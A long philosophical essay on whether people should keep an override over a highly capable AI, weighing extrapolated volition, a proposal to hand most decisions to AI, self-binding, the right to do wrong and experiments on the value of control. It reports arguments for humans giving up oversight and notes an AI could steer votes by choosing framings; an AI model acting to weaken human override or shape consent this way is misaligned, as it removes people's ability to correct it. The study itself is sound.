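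Enoch thinks hypothetical consent can matter, depending on why we wanted actual consent. Hypothetical water is useless to a thirsty person because it can't quench thirst. But if we wanted a patient's consent so that her treatment would fit her deep commitments, the fact that she would have consented may be what we need to know.

This also gives him a reply to the charge that hypothetical consent adds nothing to the reasons behind it. A doctor can respect an unconscious woman's objection to blood transfusions because it comes from a deep commitment of hers. The doctor needn't care whether she is a Christian Scientist or a Jehovah's Witness, or think either religion is true. Likewise, an AI that gave people what they would want could be responding to their own commitments, and not merely to what was good.

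Extrapolation can help with non-alienation. In the ageing case, people might find they could pursue everything they cared about more fully than before. But it can't secure sovereignty, because the AI set aside a decision they had made. Enoch thinks it would be ludicrous to coerce someone in a political deadlock and tell her that her liberty is intact because her deeper commitments favour the policy. He compares this with sex, where a refusal is final whatever the person would have agreed to under other conditions. By this standard, acting on extrapolated wishes isn't self-government, even when people are pleased with the result.

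Extrapolated volition doesn't guarantee even non-alienation. Enoch thinks a transfusion would be an assault on the Christian Scientist's self even if full rationality would lead her to give up her religion, because the religion is central to who she is. An AI that acted on what she would want if she knew more might conclude that she would give up her faith, and then treat her as if she had never had it. Yudkowsky can reply that the AI would extrapolate people only as they wish it to, and she may not want it to set her faith aside. That would protect her, but if many people set similar limits, the AI would have much less room to correct their moral mistakes.

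The AI also might not serve the deep commitments of minorities. Yudkowsky conceded that even after extrapolation, 80% of humanity might want a rule that let people create and torture innocent beings on their own computers. When Christian Rovner, another questioner, objected that a majority might coerce a minority, Yudkowsky agreed that it might. He preferred to start with a collective process because it could later choose to give each person her own way, whereas a process that began with separate individual wishes could never become collective.

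Arbital suggests a check on cruel majorities. The AI would first extrapolate the volition of everyone on Earth, then test whether the extrapolated volition of the project's contributors would accept the result. If not, the AI would extrapolate humanity again, leaving out any parts of people's decision-making that would ignore everyone else's wishes and welfare if given unchecked power. If the contributors' extrapolated volition rejected the second result too, the AI would shut down. This might prevent a disaster, but it gives a veto to contributors, who by Yudkowsky's earlier argument have no special standing. The AI would also predict the contributors' vote instead of letting them cast it themselves.

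### Decisions that betray a person's own will

A defender of extrapolated volition can answer that actual decisions are overrated. People vote when they are tired, frightened or misinformed, and often regret the result. In another article, Enoch starts from the idea that consent is extremely important yet often suspicious. If most votes against ending ageing came from a false belief about overcrowding, it may seem perverse to call the result humanity's will. Yudkowsky argues that direct voting is a bad idea for now because people's decisions don't match their volitions.

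This reply is serious because sovereignty is valuable partly as a way for people to carry out their will. Enoch's example of a weak-willed Christian Scientist tests it. The man is as committed to his religion as anyone, but when he thinks he may die, he gives in and asks for blood. His decision betrays his deepest commitment, yet Enoch thinks doctors clearly should give him the transfusion. If they should do so because the decision is his to make, then an actual decision can have authority even when it goes against the person's will. But the case isn't decisive, since Enoch allows that the transfusion may instead be justified because the religion is wrong or because the man has good reasons to live.

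The defender's reply also doesn't go far enough to justify replacing people's decisions. If the voters are wrong about overcrowding, the AI can tell them so, ask them to wait a year and let them vote again. If they refuse again after hearing and understanding the facts, their refusal is much harder to dismiss as a factual mistake. The AI might still predict that they would agree after fifty years of personal growth, but acting on that prediction would mean overriding their current views in favor of views they haven't come to hold.

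Sometimes there is no time for a second vote, or nobody has made a decision. Ronald Dworkin accepts that when a doctor finds a man unconscious and bleeding, it matters whether the man would consent to a transfusion. If he would have said yes, he loses nothing by not being asked. Much of what a powerful AI did would be like this, because humanity could never vote on all of it. The AI could therefore follow people's extrapolated wishes when they hadn't said what they wanted, while an override would let them refuse when they disagreed.

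Yudkowsky already wanted his AI to listen carefully for a "no" from people's extrapolated selves. An arrangement of this kind would also give weight to a "no" from living people. He could object that living people would sometimes refuse things they would later be grateful for, as people in 1800 might have refused interracial marriage. A defender of override has to accept this drawback, which is harder when the refusal mainly harms someone else.

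### Bostrom's alternatives

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom took Yudkowsky's proposal seriously and compared it with AI that aims at morality directly. Häggström (2014) discusses the option Bostrom calls moral rightness, in which a superintelligence would work out what is morally right and do it. The rationale is that it might succeed where humans fail. *Superintelligence* (2020), an online summary of Bostrom's chapter, describes a fallback in which an AI that can't find non-relative moral truths would act on humanity's extrapolated volition or shut itself down.

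Bostrom's other option is moral permissibility. The AI would rule out morally wrong actions and choose, from the rest, the one that best matches humanity's extrapolated volition.

These goals could lead to very different futures. Suppose, as in Conitzer's example, that it would be morally best to let humanity go extinct and fill the universe with lizards. An AI aimed at moral rightness would do so. If letting humanity survive was also permissible, an AI aimed at moral permissibility would presumably let people live, since they would want to. Yudkowsky's AI would let them live even if their survival was wrong, as long as their extrapolated wishes agreed on it.

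An AI aimed at moral rightness is the closest of the three to Yudkowsky's external god, because human wishes would count only as far as they matter morally. An AI aimed at moral permissibility would give people's extrapolated wishes more influence, but it wouldn't act on them when doing so would be wrong. Yudkowsky says there are things he wouldn't help people get even if they coherently wanted them, and he thinks the AI should refuse too. But he doesn't write such limits into its starting design, for the same reason he leaves out a bill of rights.

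The difference between the goals would be smaller if morality depended on extrapolated volition. Arbital's *Extrapolated volition (normative moral theory)* describes a theory in which asking what is right amounts to asking where our present way of deciding would lead if we knew more and reasoned better. Even then, one person's extrapolated volition might differ from humanity's, and that person could think Yudkowsky's AI was doing something wrong.

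None of the three goals guarantees living people an override. An AI aimed at moral rightness might give them one if self-determination mattered enough, and Yudkowsky's AI might if it predicted that they would want one after reflection. But the override would then depend on the AI's conclusion about them, and they could lose it if that conclusion changed.

### Yudkowsky's later doubts

The later account on Arbital says that extrapolated volition is too difficult a goal for a first attempt at an AI smarter than humans. The AI would have to act by itself on an open-ended mission, and even phrases such as "know more" are complicated and depend on values. Arbital suggests that developers first build a "Task AGI", a general AI that carries out limited tasks, and use it to remove the immediate danger from other AI projects. Extrapolated volition might then be a goal everyone could accept for the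 second AI.

People who accept the general idea would still have to agree on whose volition to extrapolate. Arbital proposes including all living humans, even young children and people who have never heard of AI. Animals and the dead would count only if living people's extrapolated wishes included them. A reader commenting on the page lists alternatives, such as counting everyone who has ever lived, counting future generations, or weighting people by their present influence, and doubts that any of them is an obvious point of agreement. Yudkowsky admitted in 2004 that "the decision to hand decisions to humanity is still a decision."

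The method of combining people's wishes matters just as much. Bostrom had suggested a model in which delegates bargain, and if they can't agree, each has an equal chance of becoming dictator. In a note from 2023, Yudkowsky accepted an objection to this model from Thomas Cederborg. Suppose 1% of people really want everyone else to suffer, and that such a dictator would make the others' lives 100 times as bad as a kind dictator would make them good. If a kind dictator is worth +1 to the other 99%, the lottery is worth

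0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 100 = −0.01.

The other 99% would be slightly better off with nothing than with the lottery. The cruel 1% could therefore demand control of all the world's resources in return for not hurting anybody.

Yudkowsky added that anyone who couldn't reliably spot this problem, possibly including himself, wasn't smart enough to implement the proposal. He also said it probably wasn't a good idea for unenhanced humans to try, even with a long time to deliberate. His proposal therefore offers people little reason to give up an override over the AI systems they are likely to build first.

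## Two arguments that self-determination permits deference

Someone can accept that self-determination is valuable in itself and still think people should give up their override over an AI that judges correctly. Such an AI might already give self-determination the weight it deserves, so people would not need the power to enforce it. Or people might freely choose to let the AI decide, and so determine their own future by deferring.

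### The proposal to hand off

The idea that an AI that judges correctly would respect self-determination unprompted appears in *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* (Bentham's Bulldog, 2026). The essay argues that the best future is one with handoff, in which humans have transferred most high-stakes decisions to AI. Bentham's Bulldog is the pen name of the blogger Matthew Adelstein, who wrote the essay in June 2026 as a visiting scholar at the research organisation Forethought.

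He shares the common fear of AIs that pursue profit or have alien goals. He wants decisions to go instead to AIs that think carefully about ethics and change their values in response to better arguments. He expects them to be more virtuous and more intelligent than people, and fast enough to keep up with rapid technological change. He thinks giving humans a veto over such an AI would be like letting a rank amateur veto Magnus Carlsen's chess moves.

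He doesn't think current models are ready. Before people hand off most decisions, he wants them to look for six things:

- **Alignment.** There is strong evidence that the AIs aren't scheming, such as good behaviour in important situations where they could have misbehaved.
- **Philosophical aptitude.** The AIs want to find moral truths and are good at it. Professional philosophers might judge whether they surpass the best humans.
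- **No lock-in.** They are willing to revise their values and don't try to make their present ones permanent.
- **Coherence.** Their preferences are stable and change only for good reasons.
- **Intelligence.** They are capable enough for the decisions people give them, which for most decisions means far more capable than humans.
- **Testing.** They have done well where less was at stake, for example in running a company, and have spent a period advising humans on the biggest decisions.

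The six conditions don't include popular consent, so an AI could meet all of them while most people still wanted to keep the final say. Bentham's Bulldog does describe ways people might consent, such as a deal between groups that each expect the AIs to side with them.

### An AI that already knows what self-determination is worth

Part of his answer to those people is that if it is wrong to disenfranchise humans, AIs that reason better about morality will probably realise this. If the future would go best with very little direction from above, they will provide very little. The argument is stronger for a fully correct AI:

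1. A fully correct AI knows how much self-determination is worth in every case.
2. It leaves a decision to people whenever that is best, all things considered.
3. So people could only make things worse by using an override against it.
4. So people who value self-determination have no reason to keep an override.

The argument needs full correctness. A narrowly correct AI might undervalue self-determination, so the "probably" in the original version matters a great deal.

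A defender of override might object to the second step because an AI that leaves people room gives them a permission and not a right. Feinberg's *The Nature and Value of Rights* (1970) imagines a place called Nowheresville, where people are very kind but have no rights. Nobody there can claim good treatment as her due or protest that someone has wronged her. An AI might likewise look after people without giving them any right to its care.

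But people can have a right without the power to enforce it. A hostage has a right to go home even though she can't make her captors release her. A fully correct AI would know what rights people have and respect them as rights. If people have a right to decide something, the AI would accept their refusal without weighing whether refusing was good for them, as Bob's doctor should accept his. People would lack only the power to force the AI to do what it would do anyway. Anyone who still objects is probably objecting to domination, and the distinction between permissions and rights adds nothing to that objection.

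A better objection is that the value may lie in holding the power, which someone else's restraint can't give you. In 1820 James Mill, John Stuart Mill's father, argued that women didn't need the vote because their fathers' or husbands' interests included theirs. That was false, but suppose a particular husband always voted as his wife would have. The result would be the same as if she had voted in his place, but she still wouldn't have a vote.

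If holding an override is valuable in this way, a fully correct AI would judge correctly that it is. Respecting self-determination might then mean leaving the override with people, or even building one that the AI couldn't disable. The last step of the argument therefore doesn't follow, because a reason to hold the override needn't be a reason to use it. The argument shows that a fully correct AI would be right about whether people should keep the override, but it doesn't show whether they should.

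People who already had an override could ask the AI whether to give it up. Bentham's Bulldog similarly suggests that once people are confident that an AI is good at philosophy, they can ask it whether there are objective moral truths. If a fully correct AI told people to keep the override, they should keep it, and if it told them to give it up, they would know that they ought to.

### The right to do wrong

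Even then, it might be wrong to make them. Jeremy Waldron argued in *A Right to Do Wrong* (1981) that people sometimes have a moral right to do things that are morally wrong. His examples include a lottery winner who gives nothing to charity, someone who works for an organisation with racist leanings, and a man who is rude in a railway carriage. They are all behaving badly, but it may still be wrong to stop them.

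As Pomona College's outline of the article explains, having a right to do something doesn't give anyone a reason to do it. If a friend asks the lottery winner why he won't help the poor, "I have a right not to" doesn't answer the question, though it would answer someone who tried to take the money. Likewise, the right to do wrong might entitle people who override an AI's correct decision to tell the AI not to interfere, but it never gives them a reason to override the decision.

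A fully correct AI could accept all this. It might conclude both that people ought to give up their override and that it is not permitted to take the override away.

Wright (2009), in *Subjectivity and Fallibility in the Instrumental and Epistemic Defenses*, sets out Waldron's argument that people have a right to do wrong. Waldron held that rights protect whole ranges of choice that matter to how a person's life goes. We first establish a right to free expression, for instance, and then infer that it covers a particular speech, without asking whether that speech did the speaker any good. He thought that if rights covered no wrong acts, they would protect only doing one's duty and choosing between trivial options.

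Critics have disputed this since William Galston's reply, *On the Alleged Right to Do Wrong* (1983). Wright points out that some acts are good without being required, so people can make serious moral choices without doing anything wrong. Morally neutral choices can matter too, such as deciding to become a philosopher instead of joining the family business. Bolinger (2017), in *Revisiting the Right to Do Wrong*, similarly argues that people can develop their characters by choosing among permissible acts. She traces the intuition that people have a right to do wrong to a principle of caution. Caution makes sense for neighbours and governments because they often misjudge other people's conduct, but an AI that never did so would need it less.

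Wright gives two other arguments for a limited right to do wrong, and an AI that judges correctly poses a problem for both. The first is that people are too ignorant and biased to know how interfering will affect someone else's autonomy, so they do better to follow general rules against interfering. Wright concedes that an all-knowing, benevolent God might know exactly when to interfere without ever frustrating anyone's autonomy. An AI that judged correctly and knew people well would be in a similar position.

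Wright's second defence requires that a restriction be justifiable to the person it restricts. We may stop her because her act is wrong only if she knows that it is wrong. The defence gives her no right to do what she knows to be wrong, and people who override an AI they know to be correct seem to be doing this. They might still have a right to override it, because Wright thinks a person may fail to know that an act is wrong if she doesn't understand why. Voters who had only the AI's word that their choice was wrong, like the woman whose friend told her that eating meat was wrong, might therefore keep this right until they understood the explanation, which would oddly give them a reason to remain ignorant.

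Callaghan (2022), in *A Revision on Waldron's Autonomy Defense of Moral Rights*, limits the right to acts about which people can reasonably disagree. There would be few of these if everyone knew that an AI had the right answers. Herstein (2012), in *Defending the Right to Do Wrong*, is more useful to a defender of override. He argues that living autonomously and shaping one's own moral character require some protected freedom to do wrong, which would be true however reliable the observer was. But he accepts that some objections may show that this reason is weaker, or applies less often, than its defenders think.

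Michael Walzer extended the idea from individuals to whole peoples, writing that in a democracy "the people have a right to act wrongly". Øverland and Barry (2011), in *Do Democratic Societies Have a Right to Do Wrong?*, reject the claim that outsiders have a duty not to prevent a democracy's wrongs. They note that even people who accept such a right may not extend it to enslaving a minority or starting an unjust war. The extension to peoples is doubtful for milder wrongs too, because Waldron's lottery winner wastes his own money, whereas a people that acts wrongly usually harms someone who voted against the act or couldn't vote.

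### Losing the freedom to behave badly

The philosophers Price and Vold ask what it would be like to lose this freedom. They argue that superintelligent machines have to be morally better than people to be safe, because machines with human standards would amplify human cruelty. But such machines would probably discourage lapses that people now take for granted, such as favouring their own tribe. They wonder whether people want "a life in a well-curated moral zoo", with fences so good that nobody notices them.

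They also say that losing the freedom to behave badly can be progress, such as the freedom to keep slaves, to put children to work in factories and to smoke in restaurants. An AI that allocated a health system's resources more fairly than humans do would take some discretion away from senior doctors, and patients might welcome that.

A smoking ban differs from a zoo enclosure because the people who live under the ban can have it repealed. Legislatures banned smoking in restaurants and could allow it again, just as the United States banned alcohol in 1920 and allowed it again in 1933. Zoo animals can't remove their enclosure, even if it is excellent. This difference is a reason for people to hold an override, even if they never use it.

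### Choosing to be governed

People might also vote for the fences. Slater (2025), in *Political Decision-making, Lottocracy, and AI*, imagines an AI called Landru that designs laws using data about what the whole population wants. Nearly everyone agrees that its laws are better than the politicians' own, and politicians begin to adopt its proposals routinely. Then one politician departs from its advice, with bad results, and the outraged citizens vote in a referendum to defer to Landru automatically. From then on it makes all policy.

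The citizens seem to have determined their own future. A court that struck down the referendum to protect self-government would be overruling the people. Bentham's Bulldog adds that democracies already make a kind of handoff when they elect representatives. This is a good argument against the view that self-determination forbids deference. How much deference it supports depends on what happens if the people change their minds.

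| Arrangement | Example | What people can do if they change their minds |
|---|---|---|
| Revocable delegation | A client hires a lawyer | End the arrangement |
| Self-binding | Ulysses has himself tied to a mast | Wait, or meet conditions they set in advance |
| Irrevocable surrender | Someone sells himself into slavery | Nothing |

A client who leaves every decision to her lawyer still has the final say, because she can dismiss him. People who delegate to an AI on these terms defer to it but keep an override. So revocable delegation shows that self-determination is compatible with deference, but not that people may give up the power to take decisions back.

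Bentham's Bulldog would accept such a power for a time. He thinks humans should ideally be able to reverse an early handoff through a legal process similar to a constitutional convention. This override would be blunt, since people could dismiss the AI but not correct individual decisions. His other suggestion, giving political rights to digital minds, would be harder to reverse. Once digital minds outnumbered human voters, humans would need some of their votes to repeal the arrangement.

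A power to take decisions back can also become harder to use while it still exists in law. In 1933 the legislature of Newfoundland, then a self-governing dominion close to bankruptcy, asked Britain to suspend its constitution. A British-appointed commission took over the next year, on the understanding that self-government would return when the country could support itself and its people asked for it. Newfoundland prospered during the Second World War, but its people didn't vote on their future until 1948, after fourteen years without a parliament. They chose freely, by a narrow majority, to join Canada, but a country that has stopped governing itself may find it hard to start again.

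Handing power to AI may be hard to undo, but Bentham's Bulldog doubts that this makes it especially dangerous. People have also locked in harmful institutions for very long periods, and he sees no obvious reason why human power that may later pass to AI is less risky than AI power that may later pass to humans. This is a fair point about risk, but the two cases differ for self-determination, because whoever holds the power decides when to pass it on.

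### Ulysses and the Sirens

In the *Odyssey*, Ulysses wants to hear the Sirens, whose song lures sailors to their deaths. He has his crew tie him to the mast, plug their ears with wax and bind him tighter if he begs for release. When he does beg, they ignore him, and they seem to be respecting his will. In an interview with Forethought, Bentham's Bulldog discussed whether people should keep the power to reverse a handoff or "tie ourselves to the mast".

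Self-binding looks attractive if the AI never errs, because people will then want to override it only when they are mistaken. They might therefore give up the override now, while they are thinking clearly, as Odysseus had himself tied to the mast before he heard the Sirens.

But Ulysses expects to lose his reason for an hour or so. A people that reverses its decision after years of debate hasn't lost its reason, even if the AI is right that the reversal is a mistake. The crew also have very little discretion. Ulysses has chosen the destination, they follow his orders, and they untie him when the ship has passed the island. Telling them to take him wherever they thought best and never to untie him would be a different kind of commitment.

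The social theorist Jon Elster popularized the comparison between constitutions and Ulysses having himself tied to the mast in *Ulysses and the Sirens* (1979). He had second thoughts in *Ulysses Unbound* (2000), partly because the people who write constitutions are often trying to bind others. If 60% of voters gave up the override for everyone, the other 40% would be more like passengers whom Ulysses had tied up along with himself.

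Self-binding can still justify making an override hard to use. A country might require two votes a year apart before reversing an AI's decision, so that a brief scare wouldn't be enough to overturn it. This would keep most of what is reasonable in the story while still letting people change course if they meant to.

### Selling oneself into slavery

An irrevocable surrender is a handoff that leaves no override. Mill discussed the individual version in *On Liberty*. His principle normally lets people harm themselves, but he thought a contract to sell oneself into slavery should be void. We respect a person's choices for the sake of his liberty, and by selling himself he gives up all future use of it. Mill wrote, "It is not freedom, to be allowed to alienate his freedom." By the same reasoning, a people can't appeal to self-determination to justify a vote that permanently ends it.

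Mill's argument still applies if people permanently hand over control of society's biggest questions but keep agency over their own lives, though the comparison to slavery may then seem too harsh. In a comment on the handoff essay on Forethought's website, one reader drew this distinction and thought people might have more agency over their own lives under a benevolent AI than they have today. They could keep everything that Mill's principle protects, but they could not take back the control they had handed over.

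Feinberg thought Mill's argument was hard to reconcile with the rest of Mill's view. If a person is sovereign over her life, she should have the power to give up that sovereignty, and stopping her for the sake of her future freedom is paternalism. In *Legal Paternalism* (1971) he suggested a different reason for refusing to enforce slavery contracts. Hardly anyone would enter one voluntarily, and it would be so difficult and expensive to find out whether somebody had that the law could presume nobody had.

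Feinberg's reply seems right about a single adult whose choice is fully voluntary. An anti-paternalist who defends override by appealing to sovereignty can't easily tell people they may do anything with their sovereignty except give it up. But the reply depends heavily on whether the surrender is voluntary, and that is hard to establish for handoff.

### Authorizing something far more capable

Slater thinks that people who live under Landru lack something even though they voted for it. He compares them with an employer who has told an assistant to make important decisions for her. The assistant doesn't wrong her by making them, but she may still feel that something is missing because she hasn't made them herself. Slater adopts the philosopher Ben Colburn's account of autonomy, which requires people to be responsible for the shape their lives take. Their choices must recognisably make their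 lives the way they are, and they must be liable for the consequences.

Slater draws two requirements from this. Because autonomy is a feature of a whole life and not of one moment, a people has to authorize decisions regularly. It also has to be informed, which means having access to the reasons for a policy. Not every citizen has to understand those reasons, as long as some do and can explain them to the rest. Slater doesn't say how detailed the authorization must be, but he allows that a general direction may be enough in some contexts.

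These requirements are harder to meet the more capable the AI is. If no human can follow its reasons, nobody can pass them on. People could still give it a limited task whose results they could judge, such as halving deaths from malaria within ten years, and decide afterwards whether to renew its mandate. They couldn't do this with an unlimited and permanent handoff, because they would have no later decision to base on the results.

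The AI would also be the best source of information about whether to trust it with power. Doctors face a smaller version of this problem. McNeil, Pauker and colleagues (1982), in *On the Elicitation of Preferences for Alternative Therapies*, asked people to choose between surgery and radiation for lung cancer. When the researchers gave the figures as chances of survival, 18% preferred radiation, compared with 44% when they gave equivalent figures as chances of death. Neither description was false or misleading, but a doctor who knew about the effect could influence patients' choices by deciding which to use.

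An AI that understood people far better than humans do could probably predict how people would vote after hearing each of many honest explanations. By choosing an explanation, it might also be choosing the result. This could happen even if the AI had no bad motives, and it might have no neutral explanation to offer. People could reduce the problem by writing the question themselves, hearing the strongest case against handoff from other AI systems, and voting more than once. But the wider the gap in ability, the harder it would be to tell whether the voters or the AI had made the decision.

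A supporter of handoff can answer that people would know the AI's future decisions would all be right, and that this is the most important fact about them. Nobody knows that much about the future decisions of a lawyer or a member of parliament. Knowing it may be enough for people to decide responsibly to obey. It isn't obviously enough for consent, because they wouldn't know what they would have to give up. A patient who tells a faultless surgeon to do whatever is morally best hasn't agreed to donate her kidneys, even if donating them would be best.

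### People who never voted for it

In *The Social Contract* (1762), Rousseau argued that a people cannot surrender its sovereignty, because it can hand over power but not its will. It can appoint someone to carry out its decisions, but it can't promise today to want whatever that person will want tomorrow. In his view, a people that simply promises to obey has a master and is no longer a people.

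Rousseau's objection would apply even to a correct AI. Such an AI might guarantee lasting agreement between a ruler's will and the people's, which Rousseau thought nothing could do, but he also thought the people had to do the willing themselves. That is why he rejected elected representatives too, and said that the English were free only while they were electing members of parliament. Few people would go that far. Those who accept parliaments need another reason to object to an AI, and the obvious one is that voters can remove their representatives.

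Rousseau's remark about children is more persuasive. Even if a man could give himself away, he wrote, he couldn't give away his children, because their liberty belongs to them. Feinberg's reply to Mill doesn't help here, since a person's sovereignty over her own life gives her no power to sign away anyone else's. Even a unanimous, perfectly informed vote for an irrevocable handoff would bind people who weren't yet born.

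Thomas Jefferson proposed a remedy for this problem in a 1789 letter to James Madison. He calculated from mortality tables that half of the adults alive at any time would be dead in about nineteen years, so he concluded that every constitution should lapse after that time. Madison replied that laws that kept expiring would cause turmoil, and that the living owe something to the dead for the improvements they inherit. He was probably right about the turmoil, but a people can review an arrangement without letting it lapse. Slater considers a vote on Landru every fifty years but doesn't say whether that would be often enough. Someone who turned 18 the year after such a vote would be 67 at the next one.

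Refusing to hand off affects later generations too. If a correct AI could have prevented a war or preserved a habitable climate, people born afterwards would have to live with a refusal they never voted for either. Bentham's Bulldog also points out that each generation takes over from the last without a formal decision, and that hardly anyone would want to prevent this by locking in present values.

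Still, people who inherit an override can choose to hand decisions to the AI, while people born after an irrevocable handoff can't take decisions back. Later generations therefore have a complaint about the handoff even if the AI treats them perfectly. That complaint isn't decisive when a refusal would do them lasting damage, since an override can't restore a submerged country. But if each generation has a right to decide for itself, a fully correct AI would respect that right by asking them and accepting their answer, which would make the handoff revocable.

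## How much self-determination weighs when others bear the cost

Suppose an AI that judges correctly is about to end the caging of laying hens, and people override it because eggs would become more expensive. Almost all the harm from that decision falls on the hens, who would have no vote on handing control to the AI or on taking it back. Whether people should have the power to override depends on how much self-determination matters and on what sort of reason it is.

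### Weights, constraints and thresholds

Self-determination might be one consideration to weigh against others. If so, people should keep an override when its value is greater than the harm it is likely to do, and otherwise give it up. A fully correct AI would know both the value and the likely harm, and could tell people which was greater.

Alternatively, a constraint might protect self-determination. A constraint is a moral rule that forbids an act even when it would do more good than harm. For example, most people think a surgeon must not kill one patient to give his organs to five others. If a similar rule protects self-determination, even an AI that judges correctly must not take away people's override to help the hens, however many there are. But, like Waldron's right to do wrong, the rule limits only what the AI may do to people and doesn't excuse what people do to hens.

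An absolute constraint would protect the override even if people were about to use it to block the cure for a plague killing half the world. Few philosophers would accept that. Nozick, who called such rules side constraints, left open whether people may break them to avoid "catastrophic moral horror". A threshold constraint holds in ordinary cases but yields when obeying it would do enough harm. Under it, an AI that was right would have to accept many bad human decisions but could set aside a disastrous one.

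It is hard to say how much harm would justify letting the AI override people. If the threshold is a million deaths, the AI must respect a vote that will kill 999,999 people but may ignore a vote that will kill one more. *Deontology at the Threshold* (2000), by the legal philosopher Larry Alexander, raises this kind of objection. Somebody also has to judge when the harm is large enough. If the AI judges, it can override people whenever it thinks too much is at stake. If people judge, they can always deny that the harm is so large. A human court might do better than either, though it would sometimes be wrong when mistakes did the most harm.

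### A break-even example

A simple calculation shows how the weighing might go. Let h be the value of holding an override, u the value of using it, l the loss from a mistaken use, and q the chance of such a use over the same period. Every use against a correct AI is mistaken, so u is only what people gain by acting on their own judgement. People should keep the override when

h + qu > ql.

If l is larger than u, this is the same as

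q < h / (l − u).

With h = 10, u = 5 and l = 100, people should keep the override if q is below 10/95, or about 0.105. The numbers are only illustrative, since nobody has a unit for measuring self-determination, but the example shows which quantities matter. A follower of Raz might say that a bad choice is no better for being one's own and set u to zero, but that would lower the limit only to 0.1.

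The size of the loss matters much more. If the loss l is 1,000, the highest acceptable chance q of a mistaken use is about 0.01, and if l is a million, it is about 0.00001. This limit shrinks towards zero as l grows, so for any fixed chance of a mistaken use, however small, there is some loss large enough that people should give up the override. It would be worth keeping whatever the stakes only if they were certain never to use it.

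Even when everyone knows that the AI is correct, q may not be tiny. Bentham's Bulldog argues that people tend to make the moral changes they mind least, so the errors left for an AI to correct will be the ones people are most attached to. He points out that people who conclude that eating meat is wrong rarely change what they eat. If he is right, people who knew that caging hens was wrong might well vote for it anyway.

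The calculation treats self-determination as something to weigh. The table compares this approach with the two kinds of constraint. It keeps h at 10 and u at 5, sets q at 0.05, and uses an assumed threshold of 1,000 for expected loss (ql).

| Loss from a mistaken use | Expected loss | Weighing | Absolute constraint | Constraint with a threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5 | Keep override | Keep override | Keep override |
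| 10,000 | 500 | Give it up | Keep override | Keep override |
| 1,000,000 | 50,000 | Give it up | Keep override | Give it up |

### What people pay to stay in control

Economists have tried to measure something like h by finding out how much money people give up to decide for themselves. Owens, Grossman and Fackler (2014), in *The Control Premium*, let participants bet either on themselves or on a partner answering a quiz question correctly. They also asked how likely participants thought each outcome was, to separate a taste for control from overconfidence. Given those beliefs, people who only wanted money would have bet on themselves 56.4% of the time. The participants did so 64.9% of the time, and on average they were willing to give up 8% to 15% of their expected earnings from the bets to stay in control.

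Bartling, Fehr and Herz (2014), in *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights*, used a more elaborate, two-part design. In the first part, a participant called the principal can run a risky project herself or let an agent run it. Whoever runs it chooses between two versions and pays for effort, which raises the chance of success. The principal sets the minimum effort she would accept from the agent, and he takes over only if he has chosen at least that much. If she cares only about the payoffs, she should set this minimum at the level where delegating is exactly as good for her as keeping control.

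In the second part, the researchers turn her choices into two lotteries without telling her. One has the payoffs and odds she would have faced by keeping control, and the other has those from delegating at her minimum. They ask for the smallest certain payment she would take instead of each lottery. Suppose she says 120 points for the control lottery and 140 for the delegation lottery. Then in the first part she demanded an extra 20 points, or about 17%, to hand over the decision.

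The average premium in the original experiment was 16.7%. Buffat, Praxmarer and Sutter repeated the experiment in Cologne and got 17.0% (2020 working paper, also called *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights*). They also tested pairs who had to agree on every choice. The average premium was 17.6% across all pairs, but only 8.6% in the 21 that worked together smoothly and 38.7% in the other nine, where at least one member felt excluded or gave up. Nine pairs are a small sample, but humanity probably resembles them more than the other 21.

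Ferreira, Hanaki and Tarroux (2020), in *On the Roots of the Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights*, found premiums of 13% to 25% in France and Japan. In one version, they replaced the agent with a computer program that chose its effort at random. People still paid to keep control, although no other person could interfere with them or be under their power. Ferreira and colleagues conclude that participants mainly wanted to carry out their own decisions. This sounds more like a concern for sovereignty than a fear of domination. But they report that Neri and Rommeswinkel, using a different design, found that people did care about independence from others.

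A newer experiment gives a smaller average. Freundt, Herz and Kopp (2026), in *Choosing (not) to choose*, studied 1,422 people online. They first found two lotteries that each person liked equally, then asked how much she would pay to choose between them herself instead of having someone else choose. Since she liked both equally, she had nothing to gain from choosing except the choice itself. The average premium was 5.0% of what the lotteries were worth, but people differed widely:

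| Attitude to choosing | Share of participants | Average payment |
|---|---|---|
| Would pay to choose | 53.8% | 14% |
| Would pay nothing either way | 19.1% | 0% |
| Would pay not to choose | 27.1% | 9% |

The average premium fell by half when the alternative was a coin toss instead of another person. So people may care who or what decides in their place, although the French and Japanese results suggest otherwise.

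A small share in the decision may also be enough. In an experiment by Estache (2025), participants preferred to be paid for their own answer to a task rather than a partner's. This preference disappeared when the alternative was a lottery that picked either answer with equal probability. People might similarly be content if their votes influenced an AI's decisions without settling them.

### Attitudes to decisions by AI

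*Delegating in the Age of AI* (Ivanova-Stenzel and Tolksdorf, 2025) reports the experiment closest to the case of a correct AI. Participants could delegate hiring and forecasting decisions to an AI or to another person. They delegated too little to both, even when the researchers told them that both performed better than they did. They were more willing to delegate to the AI than to the person, so distrust of machines doesn't seem to be the main explanation.

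People are less willing to give AI the final say in government than to give it a smaller role. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review of studies of public attitudes, describes a German experiment by Starke and Lünich. Participants consistently saw decisions by a fully autonomous AI as illegitimate but objected less when the AI supported human officials. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026) cites a survey in which 25% of respondents would let an AI make important decisions about running their country. It also cites a 2024 study in which over 60% approved of giving AI a quarter of the weight in political decisions and politicians the rest. Support may be lower in actual elections. In Tama, a Tokyo suburb of 150,000 people, an "AI mayor" lost support between elections and received only 516 votes in 2022.

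Tontrup and Sprigman found that many participants thought an AI could take on moral responsibility for a decision. These participants delegated to it, then pursued their own interests more assertively and with less moral discomfort. They would be poor judges of whether to give up an override, since they liked delegating partly because they didn't have to answer for the result, which is a bad reason to hand over a moral decision.

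### Whether control is worth what people pay

The experiments suggest that most people value control, but this doesn't show that control is valuable. Mill argued in *Utilitarianism* that the only evidence that something is desirable is that people desire it. G. E. Moore objected that "desirable" means what people ought to desire, which may differ from what they do desire. People pay for cigarettes and revenge, for example. If the pattern in the Cologne experiment is real, pairs who got on badly paid over four times as much for control as pairs who got on well, and it is hard to believe that control was worth that much more to them.

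Economists also use "intrinsic" differently from philosophers. In these experiments, it means that people value a decision for something besides the payoffs at stake, which could be the satisfaction of having decided. That satisfaction is itself a good result, so an AI that judges correctly would already count it, and might provide it with less sacrifice, perhaps by giving people's votes some weight. The experiments are therefore better evidence that people benefit from control than that they have an intrinsic reason to keep it.

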